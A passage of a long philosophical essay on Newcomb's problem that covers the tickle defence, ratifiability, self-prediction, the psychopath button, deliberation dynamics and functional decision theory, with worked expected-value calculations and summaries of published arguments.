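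A subtler reply to the Monday deal is that a decision theory can reasonably favour different things at different times. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but afterwards she takes both boxes. She can justify the change because her commitment can affect the contents only before the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that she has no such explanation here, since the seller made the prediction on Sunday and nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that could justify the change. The reply also doesn't apply to the original offer, which involves only one decision.

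Causalists can also amend their theory. Some require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best by CDT once you know you will make it. Two-boxing passes this test in Newcomb's problem. No option passes it in the seller's offer if you can't randomize. If you know you will buy one box, you would rather have the other, and if you know you will decline, you would rather buy one, because both are probably full. Another amendment is to settle on a whole plan on Monday and stick to it. This saves the $0.20 but doesn't help with the single offer.

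A more promising amendment drops the assumption that the buyer has exact credences about the boxes. Suppose she considers a range of probabilities, including some on which box 1 is probably empty and some on which box 2 is, and judges each act by its lowest expected value across that range. She will then decline the offer, but she will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing does better by $1,000 on every probability in the range. However, she no longer maximizes expected value on a single set of probabilities, as CDT originally required.

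Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but it is much less damaging to two-boxing itself. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells, unlike most causalists, reject the principle that you should never choose a causally dominated act, which is the main premise of the usual argument for two-boxing. They still defend taking both boxes, using a principle that connects rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

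## Whether an agent's own inclinations are evidence about the prediction

Ruth has evidence about the opaque box that neither calculation uses. In front of the boxes on Wednesday, she can notice whether she feels drawn to one box or to both, and the Predictor may have detected the same feeling on Monday. If it did, the feeling is evidence about what is in the box. Her act might add nothing to that evidence, and in that case EDT would favour two boxes. This is the tickle defence, which evidentialists also use to explain why they may smoke in the smoking lesion case. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed it in the early 1980s, hoping to show that EDT and CDT agree when a careful person applies them.

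### Noticing the pull

Suppose the Predictor bases its prediction only on which choice a person feels drawn to. It examines 1,000 people, half of whom feel drawn to one box and half to both. It puts the million in the opaque box for 95% of the first group and 5% of the second, regardless of what they then choose. In each group, 90% of people do what they feel drawn to do. As a result, 500 people take one box, and 430 of them get the million. The other 500 take both boxes, and 70 of them get it. An evidentialist who knows only this record values one-boxing at $860,000 and two-boxing at $141,000, so she takes one box.

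Ruth knows more than the record, because she has noticed that she feels drawn to one box. For her the values are

one-boxing: 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $0 = $950,000

two-boxing: 0.95 × $1,001,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $951,000

and EDT tells her to take both. If she had felt drawn to both boxes, the values would have been $50,000 and $51,000, and she should still have taken both. The feeling makes a great difference to how much money she can expect but none to what she should do. It *screens off* her act from the contents of the box, meaning that once she knows about the feeling, the act gives no further evidence about the contents.

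People don't always have a feeling to go by, but Eells thought that a careful deliberator always knows her own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge, which he called a "metatickle", is just as good. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out the argument in terms of probabilities. Let C be whatever feature of Ruth led to both the prediction and her act, and let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires.

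1. C can influence a rational person's act only through her beliefs and desires.
2. So once T is known, C makes no difference to how likely the act is: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so given T, the act is no evidence about C.
4. The act was evidence about the box only because it was evidence about C. So P(K | A & T) = P(K | T), where K is the state of the box.

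If Ruth knows T, the formulas for V and U give the same results, and EDT takes both boxes.

The first step is the doubtful one. Eells had to assume that C doesn't affect how Ruth gets from her beliefs and desires to a decision, and he thought any such influence would be too small to matter. But two people can agree about everything in the story, want money equally, and still choose differently because one follows EDT and the other CDT. A Predictor that can tell which rule a person follows knows something that T leaves out. Ruth could add the rule to her description of herself, but then she would nearly know what she is about to do, which causes another problem for EDT.

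### A Predictor that foresees the response

If Ruth feels a pull toward one-boxing, accepts the tickle defence and takes both boxes, a Predictor that relies only on that pull will usually be wrong about her, and about nearly everyone who reasons as she does. So a Predictor with an excellent record among people who examine their own feelings must be using other evidence besides the feeling.

Suppose, then, that among people who feel drawn to one box, the Predictor is still right 95% of the time about what each of them goes on to do. One-boxing is again worth $950,000 to Ruth, but two-boxing is now worth

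0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000.

The agent has noticed the same inclination as before, but it no longer screens off her choice from the prediction, because the Predictor has also foreseen how she will respond to it. Her choice is therefore still evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking one box.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) defines the problem with this second kind of Predictor. One of Neal's conditions is that nothing you know while deliberating should change your probability that the prediction is correct, given the act you choose. This explicitly includes knowing that you feel an initial inclination to take one box but will think some more. Cases where the tickle defence works are therefore not Newcomb problems in Neal's sense, though this doesn't refute the defence. Neal thinks two-boxing is right unless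 the Predictor simulates you, and so needs other arguments for two-boxing.

Lewis had a different objection. He granted that the defence shows that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also guide people who can't tell exactly how strong their beliefs and desires are, or whose choices have other influences too. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that CDT is no easier to follow, since following it requires weighing every relevant causal relationship, and that the fair comparison is between the best versions of the two theories. This reply is reasonable if the question is which theory is correct, but it is less help to someone facing the boxes who is unsure of her own motives.

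The defence also creates a problem for evidentialists who want to one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that a version of EDT that uses the defence to permit smoking will also two-box. An evidentialist can avoid this by treating the cases differently. If the gene leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, the craving screens off the act, whereas no feeling screens off an act that the Predictor foresaw directly. But this reply fails if the gene makes people smoke in some way they can't feel. EDT would then advise against smoking again, even though smoking is harmless in this case.

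### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, whose *Logic of Decision* is the standard statement of EDT, did not want to defend one-boxing. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of Eells's book on the subject, he thought that CDT gave the right answer. He tried to get that answer from EDT by requiring acts to be *ratifiable*, a test that some causalists also use. In his version, an act A must have at least as high an evidential value as any alternative B on the supposition that you have finally decided on A:

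V(A | you decide on A) ≥ V(B | you decide on A).

For the test to work, Ruth has to be able to suppose that she has decided on one box but then takes both, perhaps because her hand slips. Assume that the Predictor is 99% accurate about decisions and can't foresee slips. If Ruth supposes that she has decided on one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full whatever her hand does, so taking it alone is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. One-boxing fails the test because taking both is worth more. If she supposes that she has decided on both, taking one is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so two-boxing passes. Jeffrey's rule was to make ratifiable decisions, so under it she should take both boxes. The rule doesn't mention causes, which he wanted to keep out of decision theory.

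*Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel, 1986) recounts a case, found by Bas van Fraassen, that led Jeffrey to give up the ratifiability rule by 1983. Two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess. If both confess, they get four years each, and if neither does, they get one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing dominates, and Jeffrey was sure it was the right choice. But suppose anything that would stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably stop the other too. Then a prisoner who supposes he has decided to confess must think that if he failed to, his partner would probably have failed as well, and they would get one year each instead of four. Under this assumption, staying silent is ratifiable and confessing is not.

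Sobel doubts that the case is plausible, since strokes and truth drugs don't usually affect two prisoners at once. The corresponding Newcomb case is less far-fetched. If the Predictor forecasts what Ruth's hand will do, including any slips, then even supposing she has decided to take both boxes, taking one is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Only one-boxing is then ratifiable. So Jeffrey's rule gives the causalist answer only if the Predictor forecasts decisions rather than acts.

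Sobel uses his own counterexample, about popcorn, against both Eells and Jeffrey. You are in a cinema and would love some popcorn, but you are nearly sure the vendor has sold out. You also believe that whenever there is popcorn, the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen too briefly for you to notice. You are so suggestible that you will almost certainly go to the lobby if the word is flashing and almost certainly stay put if it isn't. Going and finding popcorn would be very good, and going and finding none would be very bad. Staying is bad if there is popcorn and so-so if there isn't.

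Since you are nearly sure that there is no popcorn, you should stay in your seat. But going would be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going. As you become more confident that you will go, you also become more confident that there is popcorn, which makes going look better still. Sobel grants Eells that by the end of this process your act may give no further evidence, but by then you already believe that there is popcorn. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends two-boxing once your act gives no further evidence, because two-boxing is better in both states. Here neither going nor staying is better in both states, so removing that evidence isn't enough to make EDT recommend staying. Going also passes Jeffrey's test, while staying fails it, because if you had decided to stay but found yourself walking to the lobby, you would take that as a sign that the screen was flashing.

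### Whether Ruth can predict her own choice

Eells and Jeffrey assume that Ruth can ask how likely she is to take one box while she is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny this. Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things one can do or not do as one pleases. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction, and he defended it in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* against Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had distinguished a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all.

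The philosopher Alan Hájek reconstructs Levi's main argument in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. In Ruth's case, the argument starts from the claim that if she assigns probabilities to her acts, she must be certain that she will choose rationally. If two-boxing is the rational choice, she is then certain that she won't one-box. Levi doesn't count an act as one of her available options if she is certain she won't perform it, so two-boxing is her only option. A principle requiring her to two-box would then rule nothing out. Levi thinks principles of choice must sometimes rule something out, so he concludes that she can't have assigned probabilities to her acts.

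Hájek rejects several of the steps. Ruth can be rational without being certain that she is, and her evidence may well give her reason for doubt. Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which choice is rational, and the point of deliberating is to find out. Being certain that you won't do something is also different from being unable to do it, since someone who has settled on red wine could still order white.

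Levi and Spohn also argued from betting. A common way to measure someone's confidence in a claim is to find the odds at which she would bet on it, but this breaks down when she controls the outcome. If you offer Ruth a bet at any odds that pays $10 million if she takes one box, she will accept it and take one box, so her bet doesn't show how likely she thought that was beforehand. James Joyce replied in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002) that this argument relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. He thinks that people count as free agents only if they can form beliefs about their acts as they deliberate, and that these beliefs tend to make themselves true.

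Hájek adds that Ruth has better evidence about her choice than anyone watching her. A slight inclination that only she can feel gives her a reason to assign a probability to her choice. Her confidence also seems to change as she deliberates. If you are choosing between two university jobs and one university raises its offer by $10,000, you naturally think you are more likely to take that job, even though you haven't decided.

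His most awkward point for Levi is that a ban on these probabilities would spread to other subjects. Let p be Ruth's probability that she will one-box and q her probability that the opaque box is full. If she trusts a 99% accurate Predictor, then

q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p,

so any opinion about the box commits her to an opinion about her own act. Thinking that the box is 50% likely to be full means thinking that she is 50% likely to one-box. If she can't have the second opinion, she can't have the first, though it is an opinion about a box that somebody filled yesterday.

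Huw Price draws on a remark by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey that limits self-prediction in another way. Ramsey held that our present choice is, for us, irrelevant to any past event. Other people can treat it as evidence about the past, and so can we later, but while we are choosing, it bears only on the future. If that is right, Ruth must assign the same probability to the box being full whichever act she considers. An evidentialist then calculates the same expected values as a causalist, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes, and the argument doesn't require Ruth to notice a tickle.

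Ahmed looked for an argument that free choices should be independent of the past, but found none convincing. Schwarz describes the one Ahmed thought best in *A dutch book against CDT?*. According to this argument, when you are deliberating, asking what you will do is the same as asking what you should do. For example, a gambling addict knows that she has often given in before. That is no reason to give in now, so it should have no bearing on the question of whether she will.

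Schwarz doesn't find this convincing. At the start of deliberation the two questions are plainly different, and they stay different for anyone who doubts her own rationality. The gambler also knows her past, whereas Ruth only has hypotheses about the prediction. The hypothesis that the Predictor expected Ruth to one-box makes it likely that she will, but it gives her no incentive to, and EDT doesn't require her to treat it as an incentive. Price has since suggested the weaker view that a deliberating agent may have probabilities for her acts as long as they don't guide her decision.

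Self-prediction can still be a problem for evidentialists. P(K | A) is usually defined as P(K & A) divided by P(A). If Ruth is certain that she will take both boxes, her probability of one-boxing is zero, so the division is undefined and one-boxing has no value under EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly say that an agent following EDT one-boxes unless she is already certain that she won't.

Being almost certain of one's choice can be nearly as bad as being certain. Suppose Ruth is so sure she will take both boxes that she can imagine taking one only by accident, and suppose the Predictor doesn't foresee accidents. If she learned that she had taken one box, she would conclude that it was an accident and that the opaque box was probably empty, so EDT would tell her to take both. Her reason to two-box would then come from her confidence that she will. If she were equally sure of one-boxing,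 taking both would be the accident, and the opaque box would probably be full. EDT would again tell her to take both, but this advice would undermine the confidence that led to it.

### The psychopath button

Self-knowledge can cause problems for causalists too. Andy Egan published an example in 2007, and Schwarz's *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* assigns numbers to it. You can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. You would like a world without psychopaths, but not if you are one. Pressing is worth 10 if you aren't a psychopath and −90 if you are, and doing nothing is worth 0. You are confident that you aren't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

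Pressing the button won't turn you into a psychopath, so a causalist uses her current probability of being one. If that is 1%, pressing is worth

0.01 × (−90) + 0.99 × 10 = 9,

and she should press. This seems crazy. Anyone who decides to press has just learned that she is almost certainly one of the people it will kill. An evidentialist has no difficulty, because for her pressing is worth about −90.

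Causalists reply that you shouldn't act on the figure of 9. Once you decide to press, you have strong evidence that you are a psychopath, so by CDT's standards you shouldn't press. But if you decide not to press, you can again be confident that you aren't one, and pressing looks like a good idea. Neither act is therefore ratifiable under CDT. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a causalist gives Ruth the same advice however confident she is about what she will do.

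*Egan and Agents* tries to handle both cases by amending EDT instead. It proposes a test in which you hold fixed, as a hypothesis, a feature that your act is evidence of but can't influence. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing wins whichever contents of the box you hold fixed, which shows that EDT misleads you there. In the button case, pressing is better if you hold fixed that you are sane and much worse if you hold fixed that you aren't, so neither act wins on both hypotheses.

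### Where deliberation settles

Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation by following how each tentative decision changes the evidence and where those changes lead. You begin with some probability of performing each act and work out which act currently has the higher expected value. You become a little more inclined towards that act, update your beliefs about the world to match, and calculate again.

In the button case, let x be your probability of pressing, and suppose that your probability of being a psychopath always equals x. Pressing is worth −90x + 10(1 − x), or 10 − 100x. At x = 0.01 that is 9, so you become more inclined to press. At x = 0.5 it is −40, so you become less inclined. The process settles at x = 0.1, where pressing and doing nothing are both worth 0, so you end up 10% inclined to press. Frank Arntzenius reaches the same result. Joyce argues for waiting until the process has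 settled, because one should decide only after taking account of all the information one has, including what deliberation has revealed.

This stops CDT from endorsing a confident decision to press, but it leaves open what you will actually do. Schwarz once proposed that some process below the level of conscious reasoning makes the choice, so you fully control your state of indecision but control your hand only probabilistically. Arntzenius seems to think that indecision is just being unsure what you will do. Ahmed objects that if you are perfectly indifferent between two acts, you have no reason to be 90% confident that you will do one of them, unless you have given up your agency. Schwarz answers that a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay can settle on the left one and be confident of eating it, though it likes both the same. But unlike the person at the button, the donkey has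 made a decision.

Ahmed also argues that CDT is committed to pressing Egan's button after all. Call that button A, and suppose a second button, B, does the same thing for a small fee, but you don't think only psychopaths would press it. Everyone can agree that pressing B is better than doing nothing. In a choice between A and B, A is better by the amount of the fee whether or not you are a psychopath, so CDT prefers A. If A is better than B and B is better than nothing, A should be better than nothing.

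Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on what else you can do. When the choice is between A and B, under CDT you should press A, so you should expect to press it and conclude that you are probably a psychopath, which makes A worth about −90. When the alternative is doing nothing, you end up undecided and A is worth 0. The two preferences come from different beliefs about yourself, so you can't chain them. With all three options available, he says, you should be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press A. The reply works, but causalists who use it must accept that adding or removing an option can change how good the others are.

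An agent can also have more than one stable state to settle in. Ahmed describes a button that costs you $1 if a reliable predictor expected you to press it and pays you $1 if not. Not pressing pays nothing. Afterwards you can bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was right and losing $1.50 if it was wrong. If you press and then bet, you lose $0.50 whatever the prediction was. If you don't press and then bet, you can expect to win $0.50. Schwarz finds three apparently stable states: being sure that you'll press, being sure that you won't, and being evenly split. If causal decision theory (CDT) allows any stable state, an agent who follows it could settle on the sure loss. Schwarz therefore prefers a version of CDT that requires the best stable state, though he also doubts whether the losing state is really stable. In another post he says that some problems have neither a ratifiable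 act nor a stable state of indecision, and that he isn't sure what to say about them.

Skyrms also applied his model to an evidentialist in Newcomb's problem, to test Eells's claim that she would end up taking both boxes. He assumed that the gap between the million's probability given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing is wide when she is undecided and shrinks to nothing as she becomes certain of either act. For example, let p now be her probability of two-boxing and let the gap be 3.92p(1 − p). When she is evenly split, the gap is 0.98, as it would be for a 99% accurate Predictor, and she moves towards one-boxing. She stops at about p = 0.00026, where the gap has shrunk to 0.001, EDT's threshold for one-boxing, and the two acts are equally good. She is then almost sure to take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain of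 two-boxing only if she started out almost certain of it.

Eells answered that people also feel some urgency to decide, which would push them out of indecision and towards both boxes. Huttegger objects that this adds something new to EDT instead of showing what EDT implies, and he changes a different assumption. In Skyrms's model, the evidentialist stops deliberating once the two acts look equally good, even though her act is still evidence about the box. Huttegger thinks she should go on examining her inclinations until her act is no longer evidence about the box. She may lean towards one box at first, but as her act becomes weaker evidence, the extra $1,000 counts for more, and she becomes certain that she will take both.

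Khan tested this version of EDT on another well-known case and found that the agreement with CDT doesn't carry over. Death has told Tereza, who is in Damascus, that he is coming for her tomorrow, and he is very good at predicting where she will be. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 units of utility, and fleeing loses her 1. An ordinary evidentialist stays, since Death will probably find her either way and fleeing loses utility. A causalist wavers, and the two acts are equally good for her when she thinks it 45% likely that Death will go to Aleppo. Huttegger's evidentialist ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem however the gap closes, but where Tereza ends up depends on how it closes. Khan concludes that getting her to agree with the causalist takes more questionable assumptions.

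Huttegger accepts that the gap may never close even in Newcomb's problem. If Ruth believes that the Predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can find out by reflection, her act will still be evidence about what is in the box after she finishes deliberating, and EDT may recommend taking only one box. Huttegger thinks she is then not acting with "integrity", because she believes that something other than her beliefs, her desires and the standard she accepts is influencing her choice. A causalist with the same belief takes both boxes anyway, but is no better placed to regard the choice as entirely her own. This account fits a Predictor that has found some quirk in Ruth's brain rather well. It is less convincing for a Predictor that works through the reasons Ruth will consider and reaches her conclusion before she does, since that Predictor relies on nothing she would disown.

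## Functional decision theory and its case for one-boxing

According to functional decision theory (FDT), Ruth should one-box because the Predictor can reach her conclusion before she does. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed rule that takes in what Ruth believes, wants and has observed, and returns an act. The function gives the same output for the same input, whether it runs in the Predictor's model of Ruth on Monday or in her own head on Wednesday.

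An evidentialist asks which act would be the best news, and a causalist asks which act would have the best effects. A follower of FDT asks which output of her own decision function would lead to the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem she works it out like this:

1. Suppose that the function outputs "take one box".
2. Change everything that depends on that output. Her hand takes one box, a competent Predictor has forecast this, and the opaque box is probably full.
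3. Leave everything else alone. The transparent box still holds $1,000, and the Predictor is as accurate as it was.
4. Calculate the expected value of the result.
5. Do the same for "take both boxes", and choose whichever output has the higher value.

At step 2, a causalist would instead change only her act and whatever the act affects, so the forecast and the contents of the box would stay as they were.

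The idea is easiest to see when the other copy of the function is in another person. Two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with a twin in place of the Predictor. A causalist defects because she can't affect what her twin does, and her twin defects for the same reason. A follower of FDT reasons that her twin is going through the same argument and will reach the same conclusion as she does, so she cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor's model of Ruth corresponds to the twin.

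### Two calculators

The theory needs an account of what depends on the output of a function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence* and explain it with calculators. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe each add 6,288 and 1,048, and both display 7,336. Neither display causes the other, and the machines may have quite different designs. They agree because both compute the same sum. If you see 7,336 on one, you can be almost sure that the other shows it too, though a cosmic ray may have struck a circuit. Similarly, mistakes in a Predictor's model of Ruth weaken the dependence between its forecast and her choice without removing it.

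Now suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever the calculator there displays. If it had displayed a different number, she would have written that number instead. This is ordinary causal dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as a special case of subjunctive dependence. So followers of FDT take account of all the causal dependence that causalists consider, as well as subjunctive dependence that isn't causal.

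Two things can be merely correlated, without either depending on the other or both depending on some third thing. For example, the Paris calculator is pink, and by coincidence so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

Two calculators don't need a shared causal history to display the same sum, although any two on Earth have one. A working calculator built on the far side of the universe, by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves, would also display 7,336 when adding the same numbers.

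A causalist can agree with nearly all of this, including that Ruth's choice and the forecast match because the same reasoning produced both. But the causalist objects that the forecast has already been made by Wednesday, and so sees no reason to choose as if it were still open.

### The three formulas

The definitions of V and U given earlier can't express the difference between CDT and FDT, so Yudkowsky and Soares use a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It requires a graph in which each node is a fact about the situation and each arrow shows one fact influencing another. To calculate do(X = x), you set the node X to the value x, follow the arrows out of it, and update whatever you reach. You leave all the other nodes as they were. Let E(payoff | …) be the expected payoff given what follows the bar, and let x now be what the agent has observed. Each theory then recommends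 the act a with the highest value of the following:

EDT: E(payoff | Act = a, x)

CDT: E(payoff | do(Act = a), x)

FDT: E(payoff | do(F(x) = a))

F is the agent's decision function, and F(x) is its output when she has observed x. CDT applies the do operator to a physical event, while FDT applies it to the output of a function. A causalist also updates her beliefs on x, whereas a follower of FDT uses x to pick out which output she is setting. This difference in how they use x affects the advice only if the agent observes something that depends on the prediction, such as the contents of the opaque box.

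The FDT formula is oddly self-referential, because the agent's model of the world includes a node for the output of her own function when it runs on that same model. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is harmless, because she can have a node for the output without knowing what the output is. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 also shows how to build a data structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

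### The graph for Newcomb's problem

The graph that a follower of FDT uses has six nodes:

| Node | What it stands for | What fixes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | The output of Ruth's decision function | Ruth sets it to each option in turn |
| Act | What she does on Wednesday | Function |
| Accurate | Whether the Predictor gets it right this time | Chance, with probability R = 0.99 |
| Prediction | What the Predictor forecasts | Function and Accurate |
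| Opaque box | Full or empty | Prediction |
| Payoff | The money she leaves with | Act and Opaque box |

Suppose Ruth sets Function to "one box". Act changes to one-boxing. No arrow runs from Function to Accurate, so the Predictor still has a 99% chance of being right. There is therefore a 0.99 probability that Prediction is one-boxing and the opaque box is full. If she sets Function to "both boxes", the opaque box is full with probability 0.01. An evidentialist uses the same probabilities, so one-boxing is again worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, and Ruth takes one box.

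A causalist's graph looks much the same, except that the top node is Ruth's predisposition. The important difference is that the causalist sets the Act node. The only arrow out of Act goes to Payoff, so the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever act she supposes.

FDT has the same threshold for one-boxing as EDT, R > 0.5005, if all of the Predictor's accuracy comes from modelling Ruth's function. Accuracy from other sources, such as statistics about people like her, may not count.

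Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that the argument undermines itself. If Ruth knows that she follows FDT, she can be almost certain that she will one-box and that the opaque box is full, so she seems to have a reason to take the other box as well. They reply that her certainty about the box depends on what her function outputs. To consider taking both boxes, she has to suppose a different output, and on that supposition the box is probably empty.

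An evidentialist's near certainty about her own choice can also lead her to choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that you can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make you do the opposite of what you otherwise would, in which case you will need a $1,000 check-up. If an evidentialist is nearly certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray has hit her, for a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1. A follower of FDT supposes that her function outputs "take the $100", notes that this makes a cosmic ray no more likely, and takes the $100.

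FDT also has an answer to the dominance argument. The two-boxer holds the prediction fixed and changes only the act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator adds 6,288 and 1,048 and displays 3,159, while the sum is still 7,336. They would instead hold fixed the fact that the prediction almost always matches the act, and then one-boxing does better. But each theory has its own idea of what to hold fixed, so this answer doesn't show that two-boxers are mistaken, and dominance can't settle which theory is right. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this conclusion themselves.

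None of this involves backward causation, and a follower of FDT doesn't believe her choice sends a signal to Monday. Some critics still find it hard to see how FDT's reasoning differs from backward causation. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes one of FDT's recommendations as advice to choose on a basis that would mean changing the past, and notes that the theory's supporters sometimes describe the same mathematics differently.

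### One-boxing and smoking

Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent can't consistently one-box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in the smoking lesion case. FDT recommends both, so its supporters have to show that the two cases differ in a relevant way despite their matching payoffs.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare two offers to a causalist. The first would bind her to one-box and take effect before the Predictor examines her. At 99% accuracy, it would raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so by her own standards she should pay up to $979,000 for it. The second would bind her to give up smoking before any cancer develops. She would pay nothing for it, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without changing her chance of cancer. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2010, and he and Soares cite Simon Burgess's 2004 work on what a causalist would do.

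So CDT itself treats the cases differently when the agent can choose early enough, though it gives matching advice once she faces the boxes or the cigarettes. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference by noting that the Predictor works out what the agent will do and acts on the answer, while the lesion causes cancer without doing so. A causalist can accept this description and say that it matters only for decisions made before the prediction.

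The lesion case also needs a different graph. The lesion makes people love smoking, so the decision functions of people with and without it take different desires as inputs. The agent can't tell which group she is in. Suppose she sets her decision function's output for the smoker's desires. An arrow runs from this output to her act, but none runs from it to the lesion or the cancer. Let p be her probability of having the lesion. Since p is the same whichever output she supposes, smoking has the higher expected value, by p × $1,000. The difference is multiplied by p because the output she is setting determines her act only if she has the lesion.

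Eells complained that the agent in the smoking lesion problem is strange because she doesn't know whether she likes smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and they also think the case is unfair to evidentialists. If everyone followed EDT, no one would smoke, so smoking and the lesion wouldn't be correlated. They recommend that philosophers replace the example with one about a blackmailer's letter, where an evidentialist pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. These objections weaken the smoking lesion as an argument against EDT, but they don't affect Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a single rule can recommend both one-boxing and smoking.

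### Other versions, and a coin that Death can't predict

Several people had similar ideas before 2017. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a 2006 book by Gary Drescher, a 2009 blog post by Wei Dai, and Yudkowsky's own "timeless decision theory" of 2010, among others. They also list Spohn, who argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should one-box. Levinstein and Soares restated FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

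Because philosophers disagree too much about Newcomb's problem, Levinstein and Soares look instead for cases in which CDT's advice seems wrong to almost everyone. One is a version of Tereza's meeting with Death in Damascus. Suppose that Death is now a perfect predictor, that survival is worth $1,000,000 and that fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version. A follower of FDT stays in Damascus, as an evidentialist does, and saves the $1,000. A causalist wavers until she thinks it 50.05% likely that she will stay, at which point staying and fleeing each seem to her worth $499,500.

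Suppose someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. If she lets it decide where she goes, her actual chance of surviving is one half. The coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, which is what she already thinks each city is worth, so she turns it down. She knows that Death will find her if she doesn't use the coin, but she compares her options as if Death's whereabouts were independent of her choice. A follower of FDT buys the coin. The example is a serious problem for CDT, and like the offer of the two $1 boxes, it doesn't depend on any view about one-boxing. It gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT, though, since an evidentialist would also buy the coin. Levinstein and Soares grant that EDT gets such cases right, but object that it does so for the wrong reason.

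### Whether followers of FDT do better

The main argument for FDT is that people who follow it get more of what they want. This is the argument from wealth again, and the usual reply is that the Predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that someone could design a problem to reward any decision rule, even picking the option that comes first alphabetically. But they deny that Newcomb's problem is like this, because the Predictor rewards people for one-boxing however they arrive at it, and anyone can one-box.

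Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. They say they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than EDT or CDT, but admit that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, suppose someone punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of an FDT agent. The punishment depends only on what people choose, but an FDT agent can't avoid it, while other agents can.

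A causalist will also say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends on the contents of the opaque box, which she can't control. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) helps clarify this disagreement. It compares EDT, CDT and a third theory, PDT, by the average utility agents would get from following each, and finds that no ranking is possible without further assumptions. One reason is that the theory an agent follows may affect her payoff by some route other than her act. If no such route exists and the agents' relevant beliefs are correct, CDT does better than EDT and PDT does best. Newcomb's problem seems to violate the first condition, because what the Predictor learns about Ruth on Monday affects the contents of the box by a route that doesn't include anything she does on Wednesday. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as fair because the Predictor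 responds only to the act it foresees. The two sides define fairness differently, and neither has given the other a reason to change its definition.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that you would be glad to hear that a daughter you love follows FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory were one you hoped she would never learn. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) replies that your hopes should depend on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, you would want her to follow something else. He also thinks the suggestion confuses whether a theory is good to follow with whether it is the correct standard for judging acts, which is what CDT and EDT are meant to be. He prefers to apply CDT separately to acts, dispositions and anything else being judged, so two-boxing could be the right act even if one-boxing were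 the right disposition.

Abram Demski, a supporter of FDT who answered MacAskill point by point, thinks that separating these questions only makes FDT's advantage clearer. If causalists and evidentialists could choose which procedure to use in later problems, both would pick FDT over their own theory in many of the cases under discussion, while a follower of FDT would stay with FDT.

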